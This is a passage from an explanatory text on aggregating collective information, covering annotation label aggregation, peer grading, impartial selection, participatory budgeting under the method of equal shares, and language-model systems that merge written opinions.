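| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | 0.18 |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | 0.18 |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | No | 0.33 |
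| 7 | No | Yes | – | Tie | 0.31 |

We first treat the six majority labels as correct and leave out the tie. Omar answers "yes" to all three pairs whose majority label is "yes", and to two of the three whose majority label is "no". Such small counts can easily give error rates of exactly zero, so we add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to each group of three. Omar's estimated probability of answering "yes" is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 if the true label is "yes", and (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6 if it is "no".

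| | Answers "yes" if the truth is "yes" | Answers "yes" if the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Petra | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Next, we use these rates to estimate the labels again. For Pair 7, Nina answers "no" and Omar answers "yes". The probability of these answers is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the truth is "yes", and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it is "no". Half of the majority labels are "yes", so we treat the two as equally likely beforehand. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. This breaks the tie in favor of Nina's answer, because Omar answers "yes" to nearly everything.

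The next round uses these probabilities instead of the majority labels, so Pair 2 counts as 0.57 of a "yes" and 0.43 of a "no". After that round, Pair 2's probability of "yes" falls to just under one half, which overturns a 2–1 majority. Seven pairs are far too few to justify overturning it, but with more data the same steps can reveal real differences between annotators. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

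An annotator who always answers "yes" has no effect on the estimated labels. One who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because we can reverse the answers. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators are always wrong.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in about 1,000 sentences each, with up to 25 workers per sentence. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the estimated labels had a probability above 0.99. Each label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label from a trained student. But the method assumes that workers make mistakes independently, given the true label. If many of them misread a difficult sentence in the same way, the true probability may be well below 0.99.

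### Correcting bias without estimating the truth

Endriss and Fernández start from axioms instead of a model of errors. They accept anonymity when nothing is known about the annotators, but they reject independence, because an annotator's labels for other items can reveal a bias.

One of their rules gives each vote for a category a weight of 1, plus the category's share of all labels, minus its share of that annotator's labels. In the seven-pair example, "yes" makes up 0.60 of all labels (12 of 20) and 0.86 of Omar's. Omar's "yes" to Pair 7 therefore has a weight of 1 + 0.60 − 0.86 = 0.74. Nina's "no" has a weight of 1 + 0.40 − 0.43 = 0.97, so "no" wins. Pair 2 remains a "yes", by 1.77 to 0.73. The rule adjusts only for how unusually often an annotator uses a label and, unlike the Dawid–Skene method, doesn't estimate who is right.

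Kruger, Endriss and colleagues (2014), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, proved that with two categories, this correction makes no difference if every annotator labels every item. To see why, let f be an annotator's own share of "yes" labels and F the overall share. A "yes" adds 1 + F − f to the total for "yes", and a "no" adds 1 − F + f to the total for "no". Subtracting one total from the other shows that "yes" wins if:

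number of "yes" votes − number of "no" votes > the sum of (f − F) over everyone who labelled the item

If every annotator labels every item, F is the average of the annotators' shares, so the sum is zero and the rule is ordinary majority voting. The correction matters only when annotators label different items. It then adjusts for the chance that an item was labeled by annotators who say "yes" more often than most.

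Endriss and Fernández tested three rules of this kind on the entailment labels. They also tested a "greedy" rule that repeatedly accepts the label with the largest majority and drops annotators who disagree with too many of the accepted labels.

| Rule | Agreement with the expert labels |
|---|---|
| Majority, random tie-breaking | 89.7% |
| Majority, ties count as "no" | 91.9% |
| Three bias-correcting rules | 90.8–91.5% |
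| Greedy, no disagreements allowed | 86.6% |
| Greedy, up to 15 disagreements allowed | 92.5% |

The best rule beats a majority vote that counts ties as "no" by only about five pairs out of 800. This small lead may be luck, because Endriss and Fernández tried several limits on disagreement and compared the results with the same expert labels.

Kruger and colleagues found similarly small overall gains when workers sorted 300 questions from telephone calls into four types. Plurality was right 85.7% of the time, and four bias-correcting rules were right 86.7–87.7%. The choice of rule mattered more for rhetorical questions, a label that workers generally used too rarely. Plurality found only 42% of them, while a rule that gives a label more weight the more rarely a worker uses it found 73%. However, 28% of the questions that this rule labelled as rhetorical were not, compared with 10% under plurality.

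A better rule can also save money. Endriss (2015), in *Collective Annotation*, weighted annotators by how often they agreed with the majority. This rule was as accurate with six labels per item as a simple majority vote was with ten.

### Adding language models

Language models can supply labels too. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers on several tasks.

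A group can treat a model as one more annotator, but different models may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Two people are each right 75% of the time, independently of the models and each other. A majority vote of all five always follows the models, so it is right 80% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method doesn't help if it starts from the majority labels, because the models then appear to make no mistakes. If we count the three models as one annotator, a majority vote is right 86% of the time.

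Labels from different people may have the same problem. Also in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model.

Another approach is to use people's labels to correct a model's. Suppose a model labels 10,000 online comments and classes 30% as abusive. People then label a random sample of 500 and class 24% as abusive, while the model classed 31% of the same sample as abusive. The model's figure is seven points too high in the sample, so a better estimate for all the comments is 23%. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It corrects the overall percentage but doesn't identify which comments the model got wrong.

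### When disagreement is not error

Endriss and Fernández doubt that questions about language always have one true answer in the way that a medical diagnosis does. For one of the 800 pairs, the question is whether "Peugeot manufactures cars" follows from "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory". Some readers may say yes because car factories make cars, while others may say no because a newly renovated factory might not have reopened. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about entailment often persist when researchers collect more ratings or provide more context.

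Treating such disagreement as error can produce false certainty, as it did for the friends choosing a day for their party. If speakers split 60–40 over an ambiguous question, a method that assumes one true answer gives a more certain result as researchers collect more labels, even though the speakers are still split 60–40.

Researchers could instead publish the 60–40 split. The result would be a probability rather than a yes/no label like the inputs, but it would show that people disagree.

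Disagreement can also show that the categories are badly drawn. In 19% of Passonneau and Carpenter's sentences with the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose the sense of meeting a need, while the workers' most common choice was satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary they were using dropped the second sense.

### Grading by classmates

Popular online courses can have 50,000 students, too many for staff to grade their essays. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) studies a system in which each student ranks k classmates' papers and k students rank each paper. Students submit rankings instead of marks because they have little experience of marking and might give everyone low marks to improve their own position. A first place is worth k points, a second place k − 1, and so on down to one point for last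 place. The course then ranks all the papers by their total points, as under the Borda rule.

Seven students can each rank three of seven papers, using the lists 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Suppose the papers are numbered from best to worst and nobody makes a mistake. Paper 1 comes first three times and gets nine points, and Paper 4 comes second three times and gets six. The totals for Papers 1 to 7 are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which gives the correct ranking. This works because every two papers appear together in exactly one list.

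A large course can't arrange for every pair of papers to share a list. If each student ranks k papers and each paper appears on k lists, a paper shares a list with at most k(k − 1) others, so 10,000 students would have to rank 101 papers each. If two papers are next to each other in the true ranking and never share a list, the students' reports don't show which is better. A good paper may also get few points because its lists happen to contain better ones.

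Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if graders make no mistakes and no two papers share more than one list, the expected share of pairs in the correct order is at least 1 − c/k, where c is a constant. If papers can share several lists, the bound is 1 − c′/√k, with another constant c′. Neither bound depends on the number of students, as long as there are enough of them relative to k. However, c is about 49 in the proof, so the first bound is useless for lists of fewer than 50 papers. Simulations with about 1,000 students and random lists gave much better results:

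| Papers per student | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 96% |

Another rule goes through the students in random order and copies each comparison that doesn't contradict earlier ones. When each student grades eight papers perfectly, the rule gets 97% of pairs right. When graders range from perfect to completely random, it falls to 74%, while the Borda rule still gets 88%.

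Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, measured how well real students grade by asking 136 of them to rank six papers each. The researchers had written the papers so that the correct order was clear. The students put the best paper first only 46% of the time. In a simulated class of 10,000 with the same error rates, the Borda rule ordered 80% of all pairs correctly, and 87% of pairs that included a paper from the top tenth. Real papers may be harder to rank, since one may answer the first question better and another the second.

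The best possible rule that uses only a paper's list of places raised the overall figure by just half a percentage point. Such rules can also look strange. In another simulation, the best rule ranked a paper with five first places and one sixth place above a paper with five first places and one second place. A second place was about three times as likely for a paper that really was second in its list as for one that was the best. A sixth place was only 1.3 times as likely, so after five first places it looked more like a careless grader's mistake.

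### Selecting without a conflict of interest

Students don't grade their own papers, so they can't change their own points, but they can raise their position in the class by ranking rivals lower. Moving a close rival from first to last in a list of six lowers that rival's score by five points. Scientists who review one another's grant applications or conference papers can have the same motive.

A selection rule is impartial if nobody's report affects their own chance of being selected. *Sum of Us*, a paper from 2009, *Sum of Us* (2009), describes a way to achieve this by splitting the agents into two groups and counting only nominations from one group to the other. Suppose six scientists compete for two grants, and each nominates one or two of the others:

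| Scientist | Group | Nominates | Nominations from the other group | All nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1 | Hugo, Jonas | 2 | 2 |
| Hugo | 1 | Ines, Kira | 1 | 3 |
| Ines | 1 | Hugo, Jonas | 0 | 1 |
| Jonas | 2 | Grace, Hugo | 2 | 2 |
| Kira | 2 | Grace, Leo | 1 | 2 |
| Leo | 2 | Kira | 0 | 1 |

One grant goes to each group, so Grace and Jonas win. Hugo can't gain by nominating weaker candidates, because Hugo's nominations only affect who wins in Group 2. But Hugo loses despite receiving the most nominations overall, because two of the three come from Group 1.

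With fixed groups, the rule can fail completely, since every nomination might go to someone in the nominator's own group. Random groups avoid this. Suppose there is one prize, each agent joins either group with equal probability, and the winner is the member of Group 2 with the most nominations from Group 1. The most popular agent is in Group 2 half the time, and on average half of that agent's supporters are then in Group 1. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular agent. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) extends this guarantee to selections with further limits, such as a maximum number of winners per university.

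A better rule puts the agents in random order and counts only nominations from those earlier in the order. According to *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019), this raises the guarantee from a quarter to a half.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) shows that no impartial rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose two agents, Grace and Hugo, nominate each other. At least one of them, say Grace, wins with probability at most one half. If Grace withdraws her nomination of Hugo, impartiality requires her chance to stay the same. She now has the only nomination, but she still wins at most half the time. A rule that doesn't use chance has to pick one of the two when they nominate each other. If the loser then withdraws their nomination, the winner still wins despite having no nominations.

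These are worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller when many people nominate the same candidates. Splitting the agents has another drawback when there are several prizes. If most of the best applicants are in one group, giving each group the same number of grants rejects some of them in favour of weaker applicants. Impartiality also doesn't stop two scientists in different groups from agreeing to nominate each other.

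## How do cities turn residents' votes into one budget?

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones their city should pay for. The practice began in Brazil after the dictatorship, as a radical programme to rebuild democracy and reduce inequality. According to *Participatory budgeting in Europe* (2026), a policy study by the think tank FEPS, in Europe it is generally a way to select projects for discretionary spending. Residents of Kraków, for example, chose Wisława Szymborska Park this way.

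A ballot usually lists the projects that a resident supports. The budget limits the final selection but not the ballots, so majorities may support more projects than the city can pay for, as with the council that could afford two projects out of three.

Some cities use "knapsack" ballots, which ask each resident to choose a set of projects that fits the budget. The projects that win a majority can still exceed the budget together. Suppose three projects cost 50 each, the budget is 100, and three voters each choose a different pair. Every ballot fits the budget, but each project wins 2–1, and all three cost 150.

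Most cities use a greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. The result is always affordable, but many residents may get none of the projects they voted for.

### Two ways to spend 100

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six of them approve projects A1, A2 and A3, which cost 30 each. The other four approve only B, which costs 40. The greedy rule funds all three A projects for 90. That leaves 10, which is too little for B, so 40% of the voters get nothing.

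In this case, a majority supports each A project but not B, and this majority view is affordable. The rule that maximises agreement with the ballots also chooses all the A projects and not B. That set matches 24 of the 40 yes/no answers, while two A projects and B match 20. The objection to this result is that six people decide how to spend everyone's money.

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose a rule that gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can only pay for projects that the voter supports. Here each voter starts with 10:

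| Purchase | Who pays | Each pays | Each A supporter has left | Each B supporter has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| A1, for 30 | Six A supporters | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A2, for 30 | Six A supporters | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B, for 40 | Four B supporters | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A3's supporters have no money left, so it loses. This result satisfies 16 approvals instead of 18, but every voter gets at least one project.

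The example illustrates a condition called extended justified representation. Suppose every member of a group supports every project in some set, and the members' equal shares of the budget add up to at least the cost of that set. The condition then requires that at least one member supports winning projects that together cost at least as much as the set. The B supporters' shares add up to 40, the cost of B, so the greedy result violates the condition. The A supporters' shares add up to 60, enough for two of their projects but not three. The only way to meet the condition within the budget is to fund B and two A projects.

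In general, equal shares can fall short of this condition, but when it does, adding some single project would take that member above the required total.

The condition protects any group with shared interests, such as neighbours or cyclists, even if the city hasn't identified the group in advance. Many cities instead reserve part of the budget for each district. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues analysed data from real elections and found that equal shares would give considerably fairer results than the greedy rule and make separate district budgets less necessary.

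When some supporters can't afford an equal share of a project's cost, they pay all the money they have left and the others split the rest. In an example from *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a park costs €250 and has five supporters. Three have only €42.86 left because they already helped pay for an outdoor gym, so the other two pay €60.71 each. The park's effective vote count is its cost divided by the largest payment, €250 ÷ €60.71, or about 4.1 instead of 5. At each step, the rule funds the affordable project with the highest effective count, so it chooses the park over a playground with an effective count of 4.

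### The first towns to use equal shares

In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first place to use the method. Aarau in Switzerland and Świecie in Poland followed within months. Researchers then worked out what the greedy rule would have chosen from the same ballots. The figures for Świecie come from *Świecie 2023* and *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025).

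| | Budget | Voters | Projects on the ballot | Winners under equal shares | Winners under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka | 1,000,000 złoty | 6,586 | 64 | 30 | 23 |
| Aarau | 50,000 francs | 1,703 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie | 1,070,000 złoty | 2,553 | 22 | 17 | 9 |

The number of voters who get something they supported matters more than the number of winning projects, since a city can always fund more projects by choosing cheaper ones. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) reports that 18% of voters got none of their projects, while 28% would have got none under the greedy rule. About half the voters had named only one project, so they were hard to satisfy under any rule. Among those who named at least two, the figures were 9% and 15%. The greedy rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects.

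In Aarau, the third and sixth most popular projects were expensive and lost to 12 cheaper ones. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, every district got at least one project, while the greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district.

Pournaras (2025) also reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that 26% more residents preferred the new method after the vote than before it, and 44% more considered it fairer. Projects proposed in Aarau cost 48% less, as a share of the budget, than typical projects in cities that use the greedy rule. Proposers knew that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, but Aarau differs from those cities in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

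Much of this evidence comes from people involved with the method. Its three inventors helped analyse the Wieliczka vote, and Pournaras's university advised Aarau. Other researchers can check the winners against the ballots. The survey results are less certain, because 3,593 people answered before the vote and only 808 afterwards.

Equal shares is still rare. Pournaras expects it to become the standard for participatory budgeting, but in December 2025 could list only three later users: Świecie, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland. In Winterthur, 38 residents used a variant in 2025 to divide 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 cultural proposals. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how this variant combines individual votes with the judgments of small groups. The money came from a foundation, not the city, according to SKKG's *Zwischenbericht Kultur Komitee Winterthur* (2025).

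Poland has more than half of Europe's participatory budgets, and its law requires every major city to have one, according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025). Many of these cities still use simpler ballots. In Elbląg's October 2026 vote, for instance, each resident could choose only one of 29 citywide projects. portEl.pl's *Znamy wyniki głosowania w XV edycji Budżetu Obywatelskiego* reports that the top project won by two votes.

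### Money left over

Under the method of equal shares, voters can end up with unspent money because no remaining project has supporters who can jointly afford it. In real elections, the method spends only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024).

Cities usually fix this by pretending the budget is larger. The city raises every voter's starting amount by one unit, runs the calculation again, and repeats this until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. It then adopts the last affordable result. In Wieliczka, the starting amount rose from about 151 to 313 złoty, and the winning projects cost 995,079 złoty out of a million. Larger amounts don't weaken the proportionality guarantee, because a group that could afford a set of projects before can still afford it. Repeating the calculation takes time, especially in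 research that simulates thousands of elections. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) offers a faster method.

This remedy doesn't always work. In a 2020 vote in Helenka, Poland, 403 residents supported only a project that cost the entire budget, and 11 supported only one that cost about 2% of it. The 11 could afford their project, but the 403 couldn't afford theirs because they controlled just over 97% of the budget. Equal shares would therefore fund the small project and leave about 98% of the money unspent. Raising the starting amounts until the 403 could afford the large project would fund both projects and exceed the budget.

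Extended justified representation requires this result, so the problem isn't specific to equal shares. The bounded-overspending variant lets supporters of popular projects spend somewhat more than their share. The 403 residents would have needed less than 3% extra.

### Explaining why a project lost

A project that loses under the greedy rule usually has fewer votes than the winners, but one that loses under equal shares may have more votes than many of them. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds that equal shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects that the greedy rule would have funded.

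Wieliczka published an explanation of why several projects lost. One cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 49,998 left after paying for projects that won earlier. Another cost 100,000, but its supporters had only 93,900 left. Many of them had also voted for a more popular green-space project and had spent 40,000 on it. If they had all left that project off their ballots and it had still won, they would probably have had enough money for the other one. Under equal shares, people can therefore gain by hiding their support for a project that will win anyway, though if too many do so, that project may lose.

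A small change in the votes can also change most of the winners. In another version of the park example, 11 voters share €1,100, and seven of them support a €700 bike path. Their shares just cover it, so it wins, along with a playground and a children's library. If one supporter switches to the outdoor gym, the other six can't afford the bike path, and the winners are the gym, the park and the playground. The greedy rule chooses the bike path and the gym in both cases.

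Cities can explain in advance how they will turn votes into a budget. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes how Aarau used materials from a laboratory experiment. The city's website explained the calculation before the vote and afterwards showed how much money went to each district.

Expensive projects are a harder problem. Pournaras finds that equal shares favours welfare, education and culture over infrastructure, and suggests building large projects in stages over several years. Building in stages could work for a network of bike lanes but not for a bridge.

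### Approvals or points

The result can also depend on the ballot format. Voters in Wieliczka could approve as many projects as they liked, while each voter in Aarau distributed ten points among at least three projects.

For ballots with points, equal shares looks for the lowest price per point, ρ, at which supporters can pay for project c:

cost(c) = the sum of min(bᵢ, ρ × uᵢ(c)) over all voters

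Here bᵢ is the money voter i has left and uᵢ(c) is the number of points voter i gave the project. Each voter pays ρ for every point, or everything they have left if that is less. The project with the lowest ρ wins the round.

This can produce odd results. Suppose 100 voters use Aarau's ballot to choose among three projects, each of which would take the whole budget:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
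| Points from each of 99 voters | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Points from the last voter | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 694 | 200 | 106 |

Equal shares funds Y because its ρ is lower than X's. Any of the projects would use up every voter's entire share. For X, the last voter would pay a whole share for one point, so ρ is one share. For Y, every voter pays a whole share for two points, so ρ is half a share.

Even when residents vote by approving projects, the city has to decide how to measure a voter's satisfaction. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) therefore defines a separate version of equal shares for each measure. If uᵢ(c) is the project's cost, the rule compares effective vote counts, as in Wieliczka. If uᵢ(c) is 1 for every approved project, the rule compares what each supporter would pay, which favours cheap projects. In the original bike path example,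 this second version would fund the library first, at €33 per supporter, instead of the bike path, at €100.

The greedy rule may depend even more on the ballot. In 2023, Roy Fairstein, Gerdus Benadè and Kobi Gal found that its results changed considerably with the ballot format and turnout. Equal shares gave similar results across formats, even when only 25–50% of the voters took part. That matters because turnout is often low. In Aarau, for example, about 12% of eligible residents voted.

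### Budgets as judgments

A budget vote is also judgment aggregation, with one yes/no question per project. Maximising agreement is computationally hard for judgments in general, as it is for rankings. In 2018, the computer scientist Ronald de Haan looked for ways to write constraints that could express realistic problems but still allow quick calculation, using participatory budgeting as an example. Endriss cites this work as a case of insights from one kind of collective information helping with another.

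One of de Haan's formats is a type of logical circuit that suits budgets well. We can go through the projects one at a time and record only how much money is left. If two selections from the projects considered so far leave the same amount, they allow the same later choices, so we keep only the one that agrees better with the ballots. There are about 8.6 billion possible selections from Aarau's 33 projects. If all costs were in whole hundreds of francs, there would be only 501 possible amounts left after each project, or about 16,500 cases in all.

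Judgment aggregation also makes it easy to add conditions, such as funding bicycle parking only if the bike path goes ahead. The calculation is quick as long as the circuit stays small. But the calculation finds the result that agrees most with the ballots, which for the ten voters is still the three A projects.

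## Can many written opinions become one statement?

Written opinions have less structure than rankings, judgments or probabilities. They don't follow an agreed list of issues, so one person may write about what a policy costs and another about whether it is fair. No fixed constraint separates admissible texts from inadmissible ones either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to compare.

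Plurality voting doesn't help combine written opinions, because no two people write the same paragraph. Paragraphs also have no median or average, and a group can't vote issue by issue until it has decided what the issues are. Three recent systems therefore use language models to turn each text into a simpler type of information that an aggregation rule can combine.

| System | What it derives from each text | How it combines them | Result |
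|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A ranking of draft statements | The Schulze voting method | One statement |
| Generative social choice | Ratings of possible statements | Picks statements that suit large enough groups | Several statements |
| Film-review system | Judgments on seven aspects of a film | Distance-based merging | One summary |

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

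Each member writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this several times, and the members rank the winning drafts themselves. They then write critiques of the top statement. The system drafts revised versions in the same way, and the members vote again.

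Both the predicted and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares chains of majority wins. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. In the earlier nine-voter cycle, Alice beat Bob 6–3, Bob beat Carol 7–2 and Carol beat Alice 5–4. Alice ranks above Carol because the chain from Alice through Bob to Carol has a strength of 6, while Carol's direct win over Alice has a strength of 5. Alice also ranks above Bob because her direct win over him has a strength of 6, while his chain to her through Carol has a strength of 5.

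Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer a compromise, but the system drafts it in three almost identical versions. Under plurality, each version might get one first-place vote, and a draft that only the other two members like would win with two. Under the Schulze method, that draft loses 3–2 to every version of the compromise.

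In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but group members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

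Critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original 64–68% of the time. Groups also ranked statements that used their critiques above new ones that ignored them, so the extra work members had put in does not fully explain their preference.

People's views moved closer together too. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points and a 3–2 split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. It did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

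### What happens to the minority?

A single statement may leave out people who disagree with it. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, and measured where each opinion and group statement fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. The weight of their opinions was 0.29 in the initial statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because people in the minority had more to criticise.

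This is evidence against the worst fears, but the measure is rough. An opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer said they agreed or disagreed. The weights are also averages, so the minority may still have had no influence in some groups.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a voting rule could select a statement that nearly half the voters strongly oppose. Suppose a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51% of voters prefer the insult to every neutral statement, the Schulze method selects it, however strongly the other 49% object.

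They propose using the proportional veto core, a condition the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it. The smaller the group, the larger that share must be. For instance, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 70% of what the model might write. In the example with the insult, the 49% can block the insult because they prefer 99% of the alternatives to it, and they need only more than 51%. The majority can't block the neutral statements, because it prefers only 1% of the alternatives to them.

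This protection depends on which statements the drafting model tends to produce. If 99% of its drafts were insults, the same condition would let the majority block every neutral statement, and the minority could not block the insults. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method and plurality could pick statements far outside the core. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but much less well when they were poorly matched to the population.

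### Several statements instead of one

A group can publish several statements instead of forcing everyone into one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose them so that each represents an equal share of the people. The output is then a set of texts, which may contradict one another, whereas each person's input is a single text.

Suppose 100 people need five statements, so each statement should represent 20 of them. A language model uses what people have written to predict how they would rate any new statement. The procedure looks for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and repeats the process with the remaining 80. Maximizing the highest rating instead might select a statement that delights one person, while maximizing the lowest would select one that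 everybody can tolerate.

The procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate the same possible statement 5 or higher out of 6, at least one of them must end up with a statement they rate 5 or higher. This covers every statement anyone could write, not just the ones submitted.

This holds because the whole group was still waiting when the procedure chose a statement for the first of these people. It could have chosen the statement they all rate at 5 or more, so the one it did choose must have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. Everyone who received that statement, including this first person, therefore rates it at 5 or more.

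The promise to "at least one" person applies to every set of 20, so if 40 people would rate the same statement at 5 or more, at most 19 of them can end up with one they rate lower. Fish and colleagues also considered requiring that no group of 20 could find a statement they all prefer to the ones they received, but this stronger condition is sometimes impossible to meet.

The researchers tried the procedure on abortion policy, using it to turn the views of 100 US residents into five statements. They then asked a new sample of 100 people how well the statements captured their views, and matched each person with one statement, 20 people to each. Of these people, 84 said their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

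### Word limits and imperfect predictions

The guarantee assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point, the guarantee weakens by two points. A group whose members would all rate a statement at 5 can then be sure only that one of them gets a statement they rate at 3 or more. No procedure can guarantee a smaller loss with prediction errors of that size. If the model finds statements with only 80% as many supporters as the best ones, a group must be 1.25 times as large to get the same guarantee.

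The 2025 version also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Each group controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. Suppose nine people hold one view and a tenth person holds the opposite view. Two statements of equal length would cover both views but make them seem equally common. The new condition gives the nine people 90% of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tested this on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The language model GPT-4o wrote the statements and predicted the ratings. With a limit of about 160 words, the procedure's average rating was between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o all the texts and asked for a proportional set of opinions, the average was between 2.8 and 3.1. The procedure had the highest average in all 16 comparisons with other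 methods, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

However, no reviewer or resident rated anything. GPT-4o also produced the final ratings, using different instructions, so the comparison shows that the procedure does well according to one model's estimate of what people think.

### Merging film reviews

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate deciding what the group thinks from putting it into words, two tasks that language models usually do together. They used Rotten Tomatoes reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film and 21 words per review.

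A language model first records what each critic thinks of the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. If each aspect is either good or bad, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible verdicts on a film. The system chooses the verdict with the smallest total distance from the reviews, as in the sum rule for merging beliefs. A language model then writes a sentence about each aspect and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

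Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with two methods that leave the merging to the language model. In direct fusion, the model reads all the reviews and writes a summary. In the other method, it answers questions about the reviews before writing the summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10. The table shows its scores for coverage (how fully a summary includes the important opinions) and contrast (how clearly a summary shows that critics disagree).

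| Model that wrote the summary | Coverage, direct fusion | Coverage, merging first | Contrast, direct fusion | Contrast, merging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging first greatly helped the two LLaMA models. The other three models covered opinions about equally well without it, and GPT-5 showed disagreement better when it worked directly from the reviews. The question-answering method's contrast score was below 3 with all four smaller models.

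Part of the LLaMA models' improvement came from merging first, which gave them a much shorter and easier task, and had little to do with disagreement. In an example from Aghaebe and colleagues, both models responded to the direct-fusion instructions with computer code or directions for writing it instead of a summary.

The merging step can also erase minority views. Suppose 60 critics praise a film's plot and 34 criticise it. A verdict of "good" adds 34 to the total distance, and a verdict of "bad" adds 60. No constraint connects the aspects, so the system chooses "good" regardless of the critics' views on other aspects. This is majority voting on each aspect, and the model that writes the summary receives the same verdict on the plot as it would if all 94 critics had praised it.

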